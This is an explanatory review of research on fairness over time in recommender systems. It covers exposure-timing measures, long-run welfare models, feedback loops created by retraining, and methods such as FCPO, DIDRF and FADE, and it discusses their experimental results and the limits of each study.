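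The long-term test ran for 400 recommendation steps, and FCPO retrained and the labels changed as impressions accumulated. Ge and colleagues compared FCPO with matrix factorisation plus re-ranking, which updated its labels and retrained only after every 100 recommendations. FCPO ended with a lower popular share, a lower Gini index and better accuracy, though its popular share fluctuated more.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the labels. The two methods also differed in how they learned, and the re-ranker could choose only from the 200 films that matrix factorisation scored highest, most of them popular. Ge and colleagues doubted whether the fairness gap would last. A better test would run FCPO twice, once with fixed labels and once with updated ones.

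The re-ranker was restricted to 200 films because of its running time. Making lists of 100 for every user in the smaller dataset took it 90 minutes with 200 candidates and 60.5 hours with 800. FCPO took about three hours to choose from all 1,682 films.

Lu and colleagues later tested FCPO on the Kuaishou data in a simulator called KuaiSim, measuring the difference in exposure between popular and long-tail videos (0 means no difference). On one dataset FCPO scored 0.609, while two learners with no fairness rule scored 0.018 and 0.140. On the other it averaged 0.312 over five runs, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.383. FCPO's score depends on the limit it is given, but these results make it hard to treat the MovieLens findings as general. When Lu and colleagues added a reward based on whether a video was rising, stable or declining, the two scores fell to 0.431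 and 0.252.

### What simulated users can and can't show

The MovieLens tests count a recommendation as successful only if the user had rated the film. An obscure film that a user would have loved but never came across counts as a miss. Only 4.5% of the user–film pairs in the larger dataset have a rating, and long-tail films have the fewest ratings, so the tests may exaggerate how much a fairness limit reduces accuracy.

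Recorded ratings also can't show how people would respond to a change in policy. In the long-term test, promoting a film raised its impression count and could change its label, but it couldn't make more users like the film. The test can therefore show whether a method adapts as labels change, but not how quickly promotion makes real films popular or whether users would put up with it.

KuaiRec, one of the Kuaishou datasets, partly solves the first problem because it records how each of 1,411 users reacted to each of more than 3,300 videos. But those reactions come from one period, before any fairness rule could affect them. KuaiSim therefore predicts reactions with a trained model, which introduces the researchers' assumptions.

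One such assumption is that users leave early if the recommendations are unfair. Lu and colleagues found that their method produced the fairest exposure and the longest sessions, but the simulator cuts unfair sessions short by design. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) uses the same simulator and also has users leave in response to unfairness. Longer sessions in such tests are therefore weak evidence that real viewers want fairer lists.

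*Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that recommending long-tail items directly to people who prefer popular ones lowers engagement, and proposes steering their tastes gradually towards the long tail. That may work, but it means changing what people want in order to meet an exposure target, and some users would reasonably object.

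### Users, creators and recommender as one system

In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca extend the model to everyone involved. Users, creators and the recommender each have a state that changes in response to the others. A user's next state, for example, is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ might be the user's interest in a topic and *r*ₜ is what the system recommends. Similar equations describe how creators react to exposure and how the recommender learns from clicks.

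The groups can then grow or shrink. In one example, a platform has 495 users in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Each round, 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2 get a recommendation that keeps them on the platform. The rest leave, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share. Group 1's expected share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. A platform that gave each group attention in proportion to its current size would give Group 1 less and less.

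Ge and colleagues set a limit on unfairness. De Pasquale and her co-authors would instead make fairness part of the goal and maximise

Σ γᵗ *U*(*v*ₜ, β(*v*ₜ))

over a chosen horizon. Here *v*ₜ is the state of the whole system, β is the policy, and *U* combines usefulness with fairness. The policy can accept a loss now if it improves later states. They conclude that fairness over time can improve overall performance instead of reducing it.

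### When fairness raises the total

Their example with three creators, who tend to quit when their exposure falls below 10%, gives this claim only limited support. The table shows the total relevance of the recommendations when each of the 210 users receives one.

| Recommendation rule | Total relevance per round | Relevance per user in the small group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite, before anyone quits | 189.0 | 0.9 |
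| The same rule, after creators 2 and 3 quit | 182.0 | 0.2 |
| Creator 2 gets 10% of exposure | 183.5 | 0.9 |
| Creator 2 gets 13% of exposure | 180.4 | 0.9 |
| Every creator gets at least 10% | 164.6 | 0.9 |

The small group has only ten members, so most of creator 2's extra exposure has to come from people outside it, for whom creator 2's relevance is 0.4 and creator 1's is 0.9. Giving creator 2 exactly 10% of exposure raises the long-run total by less than 1%. However, by the paper's formula, a creator at 10% has only a 50% chance of staying. At 13% the chance is about 95%, but the total is lower than if creator 2 had quit. Keeping creator 2 may still be justified because the small group gains a great deal, but the platform as a whole gains little or nothing.

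The total rises more when the users who see a second-choice provider are almost indifferent between providers. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, give an example with six users and three providers, where each provider needs two visits per period to stay. If everyone sees their favourite, the third provider gets one visit and leaves, and its only fan is left with nothing of value. Two other users are almost indifferent, and redirecting them keeps all three providers in business. If each of the two loses 0.2, the total is 9.8 per period. Showing everyone their favourite gives 10.2 in the first period and 8.2 in every later one. The fairer policy's total is therefore 0.4 lower in the first period but 1.2 higher over the first two periods combined.

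In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, Mladenov and colleagues' method kept an average of 42.0 providers, compared with 34.4 when the system always chose the best match. It also improved users' average welfare, though some of the best-off users did worse. The method assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and how much attention each provider needs to stay.

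In *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025) ask more generally when spreading exposure is beneficial. In their model, exposure attracts providers, a larger pool of providers improves the best content on offer, and better content attracts viewers. They prove that if these effects are linear and the same for every group of providers, spreading exposure evenly lowers long-run welfare. In that case, an extra 1,000 impressions would improve any group's content by the same amount, so the platform does best by giving them to the group viewers already prefer.

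The result can change when groups differ in how much they improve, or when growth has diminishing returns. More exposure could improve a small group a lot but may add little to one that already has thousands of providers. In a simulation with such effects, a policy that looked ahead did better than one that always chose the best immediate match. With effects estimated from KuaiRec, the immediate-match policy did better than equal exposure, but a mixture with 60% weight on looking ahead did best. These results favour some investment in weaker groups rather than equal exposure for all groups.

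Fairness for users can also cause a lasting loss of engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues simulate 100 people whose opinions drift towards the content they see, and who engage most with content they agree with. Mixing in random content reduces both polarisation and engagement. The simulated people never come to value the variety, so no later gain offsets the lost engagement. The authors accept that no fairness rule helps in every system and describe their simulations as intentionally simple.

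*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports live evidence that exposure can enlarge the supply of good content. The researchers reserved some places for new and little-seen videos on a short-video platform with billions of users. They divided both users and videos into groups so that, for example, 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos. An ordinary experiment would have missed the effect because users with and without the change would have drawn on the same videos.

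A video lost its reserved places once it had enough positive responses, and only positive responses after that point counted towards the results. Over three months, 48% more videos passed 10,000 such responses than in the comparison group, and 54% more passed 10 million. The gap widened, partly because creators who benefited from the reserved places later produced more successful videos. Su and colleagues also report that a larger stock of successful videos improves users' long-term experience, although ordinary tests of such changes often find that engagement stays flat or falls at first.

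## Exposure whose value depends on when it comes

Su and colleagues tested reserving places for videos that were new or had been seen by few people. A rule that only adds up exposure would count impressions the same if they came a month later. Patro and colleagues use a small example to show why that can be unfair. Two news agencies, A and B, publish equally good articles about a big event at the same moment. On the site that lists them, the first place gets 0.6 of readers' attention and the second gets 0.4. The site puts A first in one round and B first in the next, but by then interest has halved because many readers already know the story.

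| Round | Interest | A's exposure | B's exposure | A's exposure × interest | B's exposure × interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The agencies have equal relevance and equal exposure, so the rankings satisfy equity of amortised attention. They would also pass a check after every second round, even though A has reached 14% more interest than B.

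Putting B first for longer may not repair the loss. If interest keeps halving, B gains 0.1 on A in the second round, 0.05 in the third and 0.025 in the fourth. The total of these gains approaches the 0.2 that B lost in the first round but never reaches it. If interest falls faster than that, B stays behind by at least some fixed amount, however long the site favours it.

The site could instead show A first to half of the first round's readers and B first to the other half. Each agency would then get 0.5 while interest was highest. This works only if enough people visit while the story is fresh. Patro and colleagues suggest weighting each ranking by how much exposure is worth at that time. They point out that job applicants need to appear before the vacancy is filled, and that restaurants benefit most when hungry people are nearby.

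### Whether later exposure makes up for a slow start

Early exposure can also lead to more exposure later, partly through the feedback loop. Patro and colleagues add that people copy others' choices and that exposure can change what people like. They doubt that continual rebalancing overcomes this early advantage, because nobody has demonstrated it in practice and "early evidence suggests otherwise".

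They cite *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), in which 1,079 people acted as employers. Each person chose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs, from lists based on data from the freelancing site TaskRabbit. The original lists each had seven men and three women, and the site's ranking placed most of the women in the bottom half. Other versions swapped the genders. Participants generally chose more candidates of the minority gender when those candidates were moved up the list, but the effect was weaker for jobs where employers persistently preferred one gender.

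The study shows that exposure doesn't always lead to being hired. It doesn't test whether later exposure can make up for a slow start, because the rankings didn't change in response to earlier choices.

The ranking rule also affects how much an early lead matters. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated posts with a 72-hour lifespan. Early reactions correlated strongly with later visibility when the system ranked posts by popularity, but the correlation was below 0.02 when it based recommendations on the behaviour of similar users. A service that wants to reduce the effect of early leads could therefore change its ranking rule instead of compensating the posts that fell behind.

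Live experiments confirm that early exposure can have lasting effects. In the test by Su and colleagues, 119% more videos than in the comparison group got over 100 positive responses within seven days of losing their reserved places, and 59% more got over 1,000. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a similar test of a reserved place for new content, in which more items kept attracting clicks after their support ended and providers uploaded more. But both tests compared extra exposure with no extra exposure, not early exposure with the same amount later, so they don't settle Patro and colleagues' doubt.

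Late compensation may also come after a creator has decided how hard to work. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which newcomers have to prove themselves quickly in a crowded feed. Many never get enough early exposure for their effort to matter. Because newcomers expect this, they put in less effort, and the platform concludes that they are low quality and tests them even less.

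### Late uploads on Microsoft News and Kuaishou

In *Measuring Item Global Residual Value for Fair Recommendation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for unfair timing in the records of Microsoft News and a short-video app. They compared the exposure and click rate (the share of showings that led to a click) of items uploaded at different times.

For the news site, articles that first appeared between midnight and noon were divided into four three-hour groups and followed for the next 12 hours. The groups had comparable click rates, but the earliest articles got the most exposure. For the video app, one day's uploads were divided into four six-hour groups and followed through the next day. The latest group had the highest click rate but got the least exposure.

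A closer comparison gave a similar result. Items uploaded at 5 p.m. had click rates at least as high as those uploaded at 4 p.m., but got less exposure on the first day and the days after. People eventually lost interest in both groups.

Click rates are an imperfect measure of how much exposure an item deserves, because they come only from the people who saw it. If a recommender shows a new video to a few well-chosen viewers, the click rate may be higher than it would be with a wider audience. The records are therefore evidence, but not proof, that late uploads deserved more exposure.

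Guo, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* that the gap between what a system recommends and what users choose can grow as the system retrains. They used records from Steam, a video game store, and added new games in five stages. By the fifth stage, the new games made up 51% of users' choices, but two standard recommenders hardly ever showed them, and a third, designed for items with little data, still showed far too few. The gap grew from stage to stage for all three.

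### Estimating how long an item stays active

Giving every new item the same boost would ignore how differently items age. A headline may be out of date by evening, while a cooking video can attract viewers for weeks. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate each item's "global residual value", the probability that it is still active at a given time. They use survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for predicting the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Here the event is users losing interest in an item.

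The method first requires past examples of items that lost people's interest. To find them, the program gives each item a score in each period, equal to its percentile rank by click rate, from 0 to 1, minus 0.5. An item that nobody sees scores −0.5. The program adds up each item's scores and labels the item inactive when the total falls below −3. An item that stays at the 30th percentile loses 0.2 per period and becomes inactive in the 16th.

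They then fit a Cox model, which estimates each item's hazard, its risk of becoming inactive at a given moment:

hazard of item *i* at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(Σ α × (item's click rate − average click rate))

Here *h*₀ is the baseline risk for all items of that age. The sum covers the periods in an initial observation window, and the model learns a weight α for each period. The item is still active with probability exp(−*H*), where *H* is the hazard added up over time.

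Suppose the basic hazard is 2% per hour. An average item then has a 62% chance of still being active after 24 hours. That chance rises to 79% if the item's early clicks halve the hazard, and falls to 38% if they double it.

The ranking score combines this probability with the recommender's usual prediction for the user:

score = (1 − γ) × personal prediction + γ × probability of being active

The weight γ was between 0.1 and 0.3 in the experiments. With γ = 0.3, an ageing article with a personal prediction of 0.70 and a 20% chance of being active scores 0.55. A newer article with a prediction of 0.62 and an 80% chance scores 0.67 and moves ahead of it.

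The method has two weaknesses with new items. An item that nobody sees loses as much per period as one with the worst click rate in the system, and after seven such periods the program labels it inactive. An item can therefore be labeled inactive because it wasn't shown, even if users would have been interested in it. The estimates also begin only after an observation window, which was 12 hours for news and 24 hours for videos, so a breaking story gets no help during the hours when exposure is most valuable.

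Wang and colleagues added the estimate to three recommenders: a basic neural model, a model that used the order of each user's past choices, and a model that used both their order and timing. They also tried a simpler version that replaced the estimate with the upload time. The table shows the share of new items that appeared in at least one user's top ten. The hit rate is the share of tests in which the top ten included the item the user chose.

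| Data and recommender | New items shown: no change | With upload time | With estimate | Hit rate: no change | With estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, basic | 0.3% | 0.3% | 47.0% | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| News, order | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.163 | 0.245 |
| News, order and timing | 10.5% | 1.4% | 22.5% | 0.187 | 0.222 |
| Videos, basic | 15.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 0.311 | 0.314 |
| Videos, order | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 0.389 | 0.411 |
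| Videos, order and timing | 48.6% | 28.1% | 50.1% | 0.471 | 0.471 |

On the news data, the estimate brought in more new items and improved accuracy. On the video data, it made a clear difference to accuracy only for the recommender that used order alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the videos were all uploaded within 24 hours of each other, so their ages differed little. With the basic recommender, upload time alone brought in more new videos than the estimate, but lowered the hit rate to 0.303.

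A separate test supports the estimate itself. Wang and colleagues sorted the videos into ten groups by estimated activity 48 hours after upload. Groups with higher estimates had higher play rates and more comments, while sorting by past click rate produced no clear pattern.

The original complaint was that late uploads get less exposure than earlier ones with similar click rates. The main results don't show whether this has changed, because an item counts as shown even if it reaches only one user. The score also doesn't include past exposure, so unlike FairCo, it doesn't make up for an item's earlier shortfall.

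### Adding up income instead of exposure

*Beyond Exposure* keeps such a record but counts income, which can mean revenue, orders or any other measurable benefit to the provider. At any moment, income is exposure multiplied by unit income, the amount one unit of exposure brings in. Unit income changes over time, so a provider's total income is not a fixed multiple of its total exposure.

The amortised definition requires that

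total income of A / relevance of A = total income of B / relevance of B

For each pair of items, the unfairness is (*I*ₐ*R*ᵦ − *I*ᵦ*R*ₐ)², where *I* is total income and *R* is relevance. Overall unfairness is the average across all pairs. In the news example, both articles have a relevance of 1, and we can treat interest as unit income. The agencies end with incomes of 0.80 and 0.70, so the unfairness is 0.01. It would be zero if the measure used exposure instead of income.

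The paper's ranking algorithm, DIDRF, fills each list from the top. It scores each candidate by adding the benefit to the user to a weighted estimate of how much the placement would reduce unfairness. At the start of the second round, A has an income of 0.6 and B has 0.4, so unfairness is 0.04. The first place is now worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Giving it to A would widen the gap to 0.5 and raise unfairness to 0.25, while giving it to B would narrow the gap to 0.1 and lower unfairness to 0.01. Because the articles are equally relevant, DIDRF puts B first.

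The calculation is exact for one placement because the measure depends only on the incomes and their squares. For lower places, the algorithm accounts for what it has already placed above them. It also corrects more strongly when more unfairness remains.

But DIDRF accounts for only the current ranking, so it doesn't give a provider exposure sooner when the value of exposure is about to fall. In the news example, it would still leave B with 0.70 and A with 0.80, and no other order of the two rounds would do better.

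The researchers tested the algorithms on two standard collections of search data, using both known relevance and relevance learned from clicks for each collection. The table shows results with known relevance for the smaller collection and with learned relevance for the larger one. It gives ranking quality as a percentage of the best possible, and unfairness on a different scale for each collection. MCFair is another method that scores each item by its effect on fairness and quality.

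| Method | Small, relevance known: quality | Unfairness | Large, relevance learned: quality | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 100% | 24.18 | 51.2% | 2.86 |
| Random order | 53.5% | 25.10 | 39.5% | 1.73 |
| FairCo, adapted to income | 86.1% | 2.22 | 39.6% | 1.49 |
| MCFair, adapted to income | 85.9% | 1.34 | 41.6% | 1.65 |
| DIDRF | 88.3% | 1.21 | 44.9% | 1.35 |

DIDRF had the lowest unfairness in both cases, and the highest quality of the methods that considered fairness. However, when the algorithms were tuned for fairness and had to learn relevance on the larger collection, FairCo's rankings were hardly more useful than a random order, and DIDRF improved on random order by only about five percentage points.

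The case for counting income depends on how unfair incomes become when a site balances only exposure. The comparison doesn't show this because all the competing fairness methods had also been adapted to account for income, so it tests only the algorithms.

The income figures were partly artificial as well. The researchers took changes in value over time from 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 shop products, then assigned them to unrelated documents using a fixed formula. They also gave the algorithms the current unit income, which a real platform would have to estimate.

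The simulation also restarted each series of values whenever it ended. The advertising series covered 31 days and repeated about 161 times, so a provider that missed a profitable period got many more chances. This repetition may suit a restaurant that is busy every Friday, but not a breaking news story, whose value peaks only once.

### Which creator a viewer sees first

The value of exposure can also depend on what the same person saw before. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) models a new platform where nobody has followers yet and viewers agree on which creators are best. Each viewer sees one creator at a time and follows that creator only if they are better than everyone the viewer already follows. A weak creator can therefore win a follower by appearing before a stronger one, but not after.

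Their remedy is a short exploration phase. The platform divides viewers into equal groups and shows each group a different ordered pair of creators. With three creators, A being the best and C the weakest, there are six ordered pairs:

| Shown first | Shown second | Creators the viewer follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | A |
| A | C | A |
| B | A | A and B |
| B | C | B |
| C | A | A and C |
| C | B | B and C |

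With one viewer for each ordered pair, A ends with four followers, B with three and C with two, which matches their quality. If the weaker creator in each pair always came first, the same number of viewers would give all three creators four followers each. Each creator gets the same exposure in both cases, so the difference comes only from the order.

Jaoua and colleagues count an outcome as fair to a creator if the creator ranks at least as high by number of followers as by quality. They prove that the two-step phase gives a fair outcome for every creator. Showing every possible order of all the creators would also work, but with ten creators it would require 3,628,800 viewers, compared with 90 for ordered pairs.

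After the first two steps, the platform can use any recommender. Jaoua and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations, each with 100 creators and 49,500 viewers over 1,000 steps. With the exploration phase, every creator had a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs. Without it, the lowest rate for any creator was 57% when the system favoured popular creators and 58% when it recommended at random. Creators of middling quality gained most, with fair outcomes about 30% more often. Viewers found good creators about as quickly as before.

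These results assume that viewers never misjudge quality. Jaoua and colleagues give a formula for how many viewers each pair needs when some viewers misjudge it. If viewers judge correctly 90% of the time, each ordered pair needs 22 viewers for a 95% chance that the better creator comes out ahead. For 100 creators, that is 217,800 viewers, more than four times as many as in the simulation.

A test of platforms that already had a history used MovieLens ratings for 100 film noir titles and took each film's quality from its IMDb score. The simulation started with different shares of the past ratings. With less than 5% of the history, the exploration phase still did better than the other methods. At about 5%, all three did equally well. With more history, the rate of fair outcomes fell to about 40%, and recommending popular films did better.

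With about 9% of the history, low-quality films lost most from the exploration phase. Their rate of fair outcomes was up to 20% lower than when the system simply favoured popular films. The groups of viewers were no longer comparable, because some already followed better films and would ignore a weaker one whenever it appeared.

This model assumes that viewers only follow a creator who is better than their current favourite, so an unfair start can become permanent. If every viewer already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best, however much exposure the platform gives that creator. This supports Patro and colleagues' doubt about later rebalancing, but the result depends on the model's assumption. People who follow several good cooks or comedians would still give the second-best a chance. Jaoua and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested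 whether real viewers behave as the model assumes from one session to the next.

### Who decides what a moment is worth

A rule that gives more weight to some moments than others needs a model of what exposure is worth at each moment, and that model can be arbitrary. Guo and colleagues discuss an earlier measure that weights items by when they entered the system. The size of the weight depends on the number of old items in the list, not on evidence about what early exposure is worth. In a list with six old items and four new ones, the newest item's exposure counts six times as much as that of the least recent of the four. With eight old items instead of six, it would count eight times as much.

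Guo and colleagues keep these weights but compare each user's recommendations with the same measure applied to that user's past choices. A user who rarely chose new items then gets few of them. But if the system rarely showed that user new items, their past choices partly reflect the unfairness that the measure is supposed to detect.

Providers may also value the same exposure differently. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, argue that new brands often want visibility as soon as possible, while established ones care more about sales. Their method gives each provider its own values for being seen and for making a sale, and requires its total gain to be proportional to what it expects. The platform could collect these values from prices, production costs or the fees that providers are willing to pay for promotion.

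A rule that equalizes providers' recorded gains gives them a reason to understate what exposure is worth to them. Suppose two sellers are due the same gain, and each reports that one unit of exposure is worth 1. They get equal exposure. If one instead reports 0.5, the rule has to give that seller twice as much exposure as the other to produce the same recorded gain, which raises the seller's share from 50% to 67%. A seller who honestly offers a high fee for promotion would get less exposure.

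Income fairness has a similar problem even when nobody lies. If two products are equally relevant but one earns half as much per viewer, the rule gives it twice the exposure. The product might earn less because of bad timing, but it might also have a high price or poor photographs, and the other seller could reasonably object to losing exposure for those reasons. A seller who completes sales outside the platform would also appear to earn little and so receive more exposure.

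Wang and colleagues' method creates the opposite incentive, because it gives more exposure to items that seem to have more life left. An uploader could raise the estimate of a video's remaining life by buying fake clicks in its first 12 or 24 hours, or could upload the same video again so that it counts as new. A platform could look for such tricks, but giving early clicks more value also increases the reward for faking them.

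A platform can avoid some of these disputes by balancing exposure within short periods. If A and B publish at the same time and each gets half the exposure in every hour, nobody has to decide how much more the first hour is worth than the tenth. But if A publishes at nine and B at noon, the platform still has to decide whether B deserves extra exposure to make up for a delay that B may have chosen.

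## Gaps that grow when a model is retrained: user groups and musicians

A bad start can hurt users as well as creators. If a service recommends badly to one group, those users give less useful feedback and some leave. The operator then retrains the model on data with a smaller share from that group, so the next model may serve them even worse. This is the same feedback loop that affects creators, except that users lose recommendation quality instead of exposure.

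### How a small gap can grow

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the process with a simple equation for each group:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of users who stay in a group falls as the model's errors for that group rise. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two groups every round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. Each group's size then settles at 1,000 divided by its error rate. The error rates in the table are invented, and the sizes are calculated from them using this formula.

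| Errors for group A | Errors for group B | Size of A | Size of B | B's share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10,000 | 9,091 | 48% |
| 8% | 20% | 12,500 | 5,000 | 29% |
| 5% | 40% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 11% |

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users, so as B shrinks, serving B well lowers that average by less, and the system moves down the table.

A gap grows only if the groups' needs conflict and people's decisions to stay depend strongly enough on quality. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which the model must output a single number. Half the users want 1, the other half want −1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. The best choice is 0, which leaves everyone equally dissatisfied. If chance gives one group 51% of the users, the best choice moves to 0.02. If the fraction of each group that stays is e^(−loss), the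 larger group's share then rises to about 51.1%, and its lead initially grows by about 10% per round.

In a simulated classification task, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. In most runs, one of them rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose training the model for the worst-served users, which doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. Their method ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. However, people who feed the system nonsense also produce high losses, so the method would give their data extra weight.

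They also ran a test in which 1,000 people copied out tweets with the help of an autocomplete program. Some copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard American English. Among those copying African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The researchers used these answers to project how many users would stay over many rounds, but they didn't follow anyone over time. The participants also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they copied.

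### What ordinary updates do to the gap

Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems*, measured how the gap changes as a recommender takes in new data. Their performance disparity in period *t* is

PD*ₜ* = quality for the advantaged group − quality for the disadvantaged group

Any standard score can measure quality, such as the discounted cumulative gain used in the FairCo experiments. If men's lists score 0.40 and women's score 0.36, the disparity is 0.04.

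Yoo and colleagues used film ratings from MovieLens and clothing ratings from the shop ModCloth. On MovieLens, 4,330 men supplied about three times as many training ratings as 1,709 women. On ModCloth, the groups were 28,374 customers labelled "Small" and 8,768 labelled "Large". The researchers treated the group with less data as disadvantaged. They trained a first model on the earliest 60% or 70% of the ratings and divided the next part into seven periods with equal numbers of ratings.

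An operator can update a model in two ways. Full retraining starts again with all the data collected so far, while fine-tuning continues training the existing model on the new data only. Compared with leaving the first model unchanged, the two methods improved recommendations by averages of 9.0% and 4.6%. (Elsewhere the paper reports that fine-tuning gave slightly better recommendations than retraining, which is hard to reconcile with these averages.)

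Neither full retraining nor fine-tuning removed the gap. It tended to be larger after full retraining than with the unchanged model. After fine-tuning it tended to be smaller, but was still substantial. Over successive periods, the gap stayed relatively high and often grew. The evidence that the gap persists is therefore stronger than the evidence that it steadily widens.

Because Yoo and colleagues replayed recorded ratings, a bad recommendation in one period couldn't drive anyone away or change the data for the next. Their results show how new data and updates affect a gap, but not how departures lead to more departures, as they do in the 2018 model.

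### FADE's fairness term

Their own method, FADE, adds a penalty for unequal quality to each round of fine-tuning. For every item a user chose, FADE draws four items the user didn't choose and checks whether the model ranks the chosen one first. Small changes to the model usually don't change this yes-or-no result, so the training program can't use it to determine how to adjust the model. FADE therefore replaces it with an estimated probability that the chosen item comes first.

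The program averages these probabilities for each group and subtracts the disadvantaged group's average from the advantaged group's. Calling the difference *D*, it then minimises

recommendation loss + λ × log(1 + e*ᴰ*)

λ sets how much fairness matters compared with accuracy. The logarithm is 0.744 when *D* is 0.1, 0.693 when the groups are equal and 0.644 when *D* is −0.1. Because it keeps falling after the gap has closed, minimizing it alone would push the disadvantaged group ahead. A penalty on the absolute size of *D* would avoid this, but Yoo and colleagues found that it made training unstable. They rely on the recommendation loss to counteract this push instead.

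Some value of λ provably keeps a small training step from moving *D* further from zero, provided that ordinary training favours the advantaged group. That value depends on the model's current state, but the experiments used a fixed λ. The fairness term also hardly weakens by itself once the gap has closed. Its pull on *D* is proportional to 0.50 when the groups are equal and to 0.48 when *D* is −0.1. In practice, the operator has to find a λ that balances the two losses.

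Changing λ later requires retraining the model. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of earlier methods for user fairness and proposes a model that needs training only once.

### When to fine-tune and when to start again

Fine-tuning adapts to changes in taste faster than full retraining because it gives recent data more weight. On MovieLens, the first model used 60% of the ratings and each later period added 4%. After six periods, full retraining gives the original data 71% of the weight and the newest period about 5%. If each round of fine-tuning halves the weight of all earlier data, the newest period gets 50% and the original data less than 2%.

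However, a fine-tuned model comes to depend on a small amount of data. Yoo and colleagues prove limits on the errors caused by outdated data and by too little data. They conclude that an operator should fine-tune until quality starts to fall, retrain on all the data, then resume fine-tuning. In one MovieLens test, fine-tuned models did better than retrained ones at first but eventually did worse.

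The main comparison is between fine-tuning every period and retraining every period, so it doesn't measure the effect of an occasional restart. A restart could widen the gap again, since even with the fairness term, fine-tuned models had gaps 16% smaller than retrained ones on average.

The next table gives the average effect of adding the fairness term to each method, and the average time per update.

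| Method | Change in gap | Change in quality | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | – | – | 774 |
| Full retraining with fairness term | −47.6% | −0.5% | 824 |
| Fine-tuning | – | – | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning with fairness term (FADE) | −48.9% | −2.4% | 3.1 |

FADE halved the gap in about 1/270 of the time that fair retraining took. A method that re-ranked finished lists took 287 seconds and often changed little, because those lists were already too unfair.

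FADE reduced the disparity partly by making recommendations worse for the advantaged group. On average, quality fell by 3.4% for that group and rose by 2.1% for the disadvantaged one. A man who now gets worse film suggestions could reasonably object that his loss is larger than the gain it brings the other group. The disparity measure also compares only group averages, so it can miss the kind of inequality between individuals that Rampisela found.

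### Retraining a music recommender

Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, included the step that Yoo and colleagues left out. They recommended artists to simulated listeners, added the listeners' choices to the data, retrained the model and repeated this five times. The disadvantaged group was among the artists rather than the listeners. Their Last.fm data covered 78,021 users and 187,471 solo artists, of whom 21.7% were women. The data included too few nonbinary artists to draw conclusions about them.

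They compared three ways of changing the lists from two standard recommenders:

- MoveUp puts the highest-ranked woman in first place.
- The λ method moves every man down by five or seven places. With seven, a man in fourth place falls behind a woman who was tenth. (This λ is a number of places, not FADE's weight.)
- FA*IR fills the list from the top and promotes a woman only when women would otherwise be significantly underrepresented, in the statistical sense, compared with a target of 50%.

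They also varied how listeners chose from the ten artists shown. The averages in the last column follow from the rules.

| Choice model | Rule | Artists played per round |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Play all ten | 10 |
| Random | Play each with a 50% chance | 5 |
| Inspect and abandon | Go down the list, play each with a 50% chance, and stop after each with a 30% chance | 1.6 |
| Biased | The same, but 10% more likely to play men | 1.6 to 1.8 |

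The ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the choice model did, and exposure changed little over the five rounds. Moving men down seven places improved the balance most. FA*IR improved it least, even less than MoveUp, which moves only one artist.

FA*IR's statistical test helps explain its weak effect. If half of all artists were women, four men in a row would occur by chance 6% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, FA*IR would allow four men before the first woman and as few as two women in the top ten.

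Giving women artists a fairer share of recommendations didn't guarantee that those recommendations were spread fairly among them. Recommendations of women were concentrated on a smaller fraction of artists than recommendations of men. FA*IR closed this difference, particularly with one of the recommenders, although it improved women's total exposure the least.

Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender affects fairness over time more than its users do. Their design partly explains that result. Listeners could choose only from the ten artists shown, never found music elsewhere and never left. The most biased listeners were only 10% more likely to play a man. A stronger preference, or a habit of searching for favourite artists, might have had a larger effect. One recommender's results also varied from round to round, and without repeated runs the researchers couldn't separate the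 effect of the listeners' choices from random variation in training.

They cite field evidence that recommendations can influence what people choose for themselves. In a study on Spotify, a higher share of women in recommendations led to a continuing rise in women's share of the music that users chose without the recommender. The simulation doesn't include listening outside the recommender, so it couldn't have reproduced this effect.

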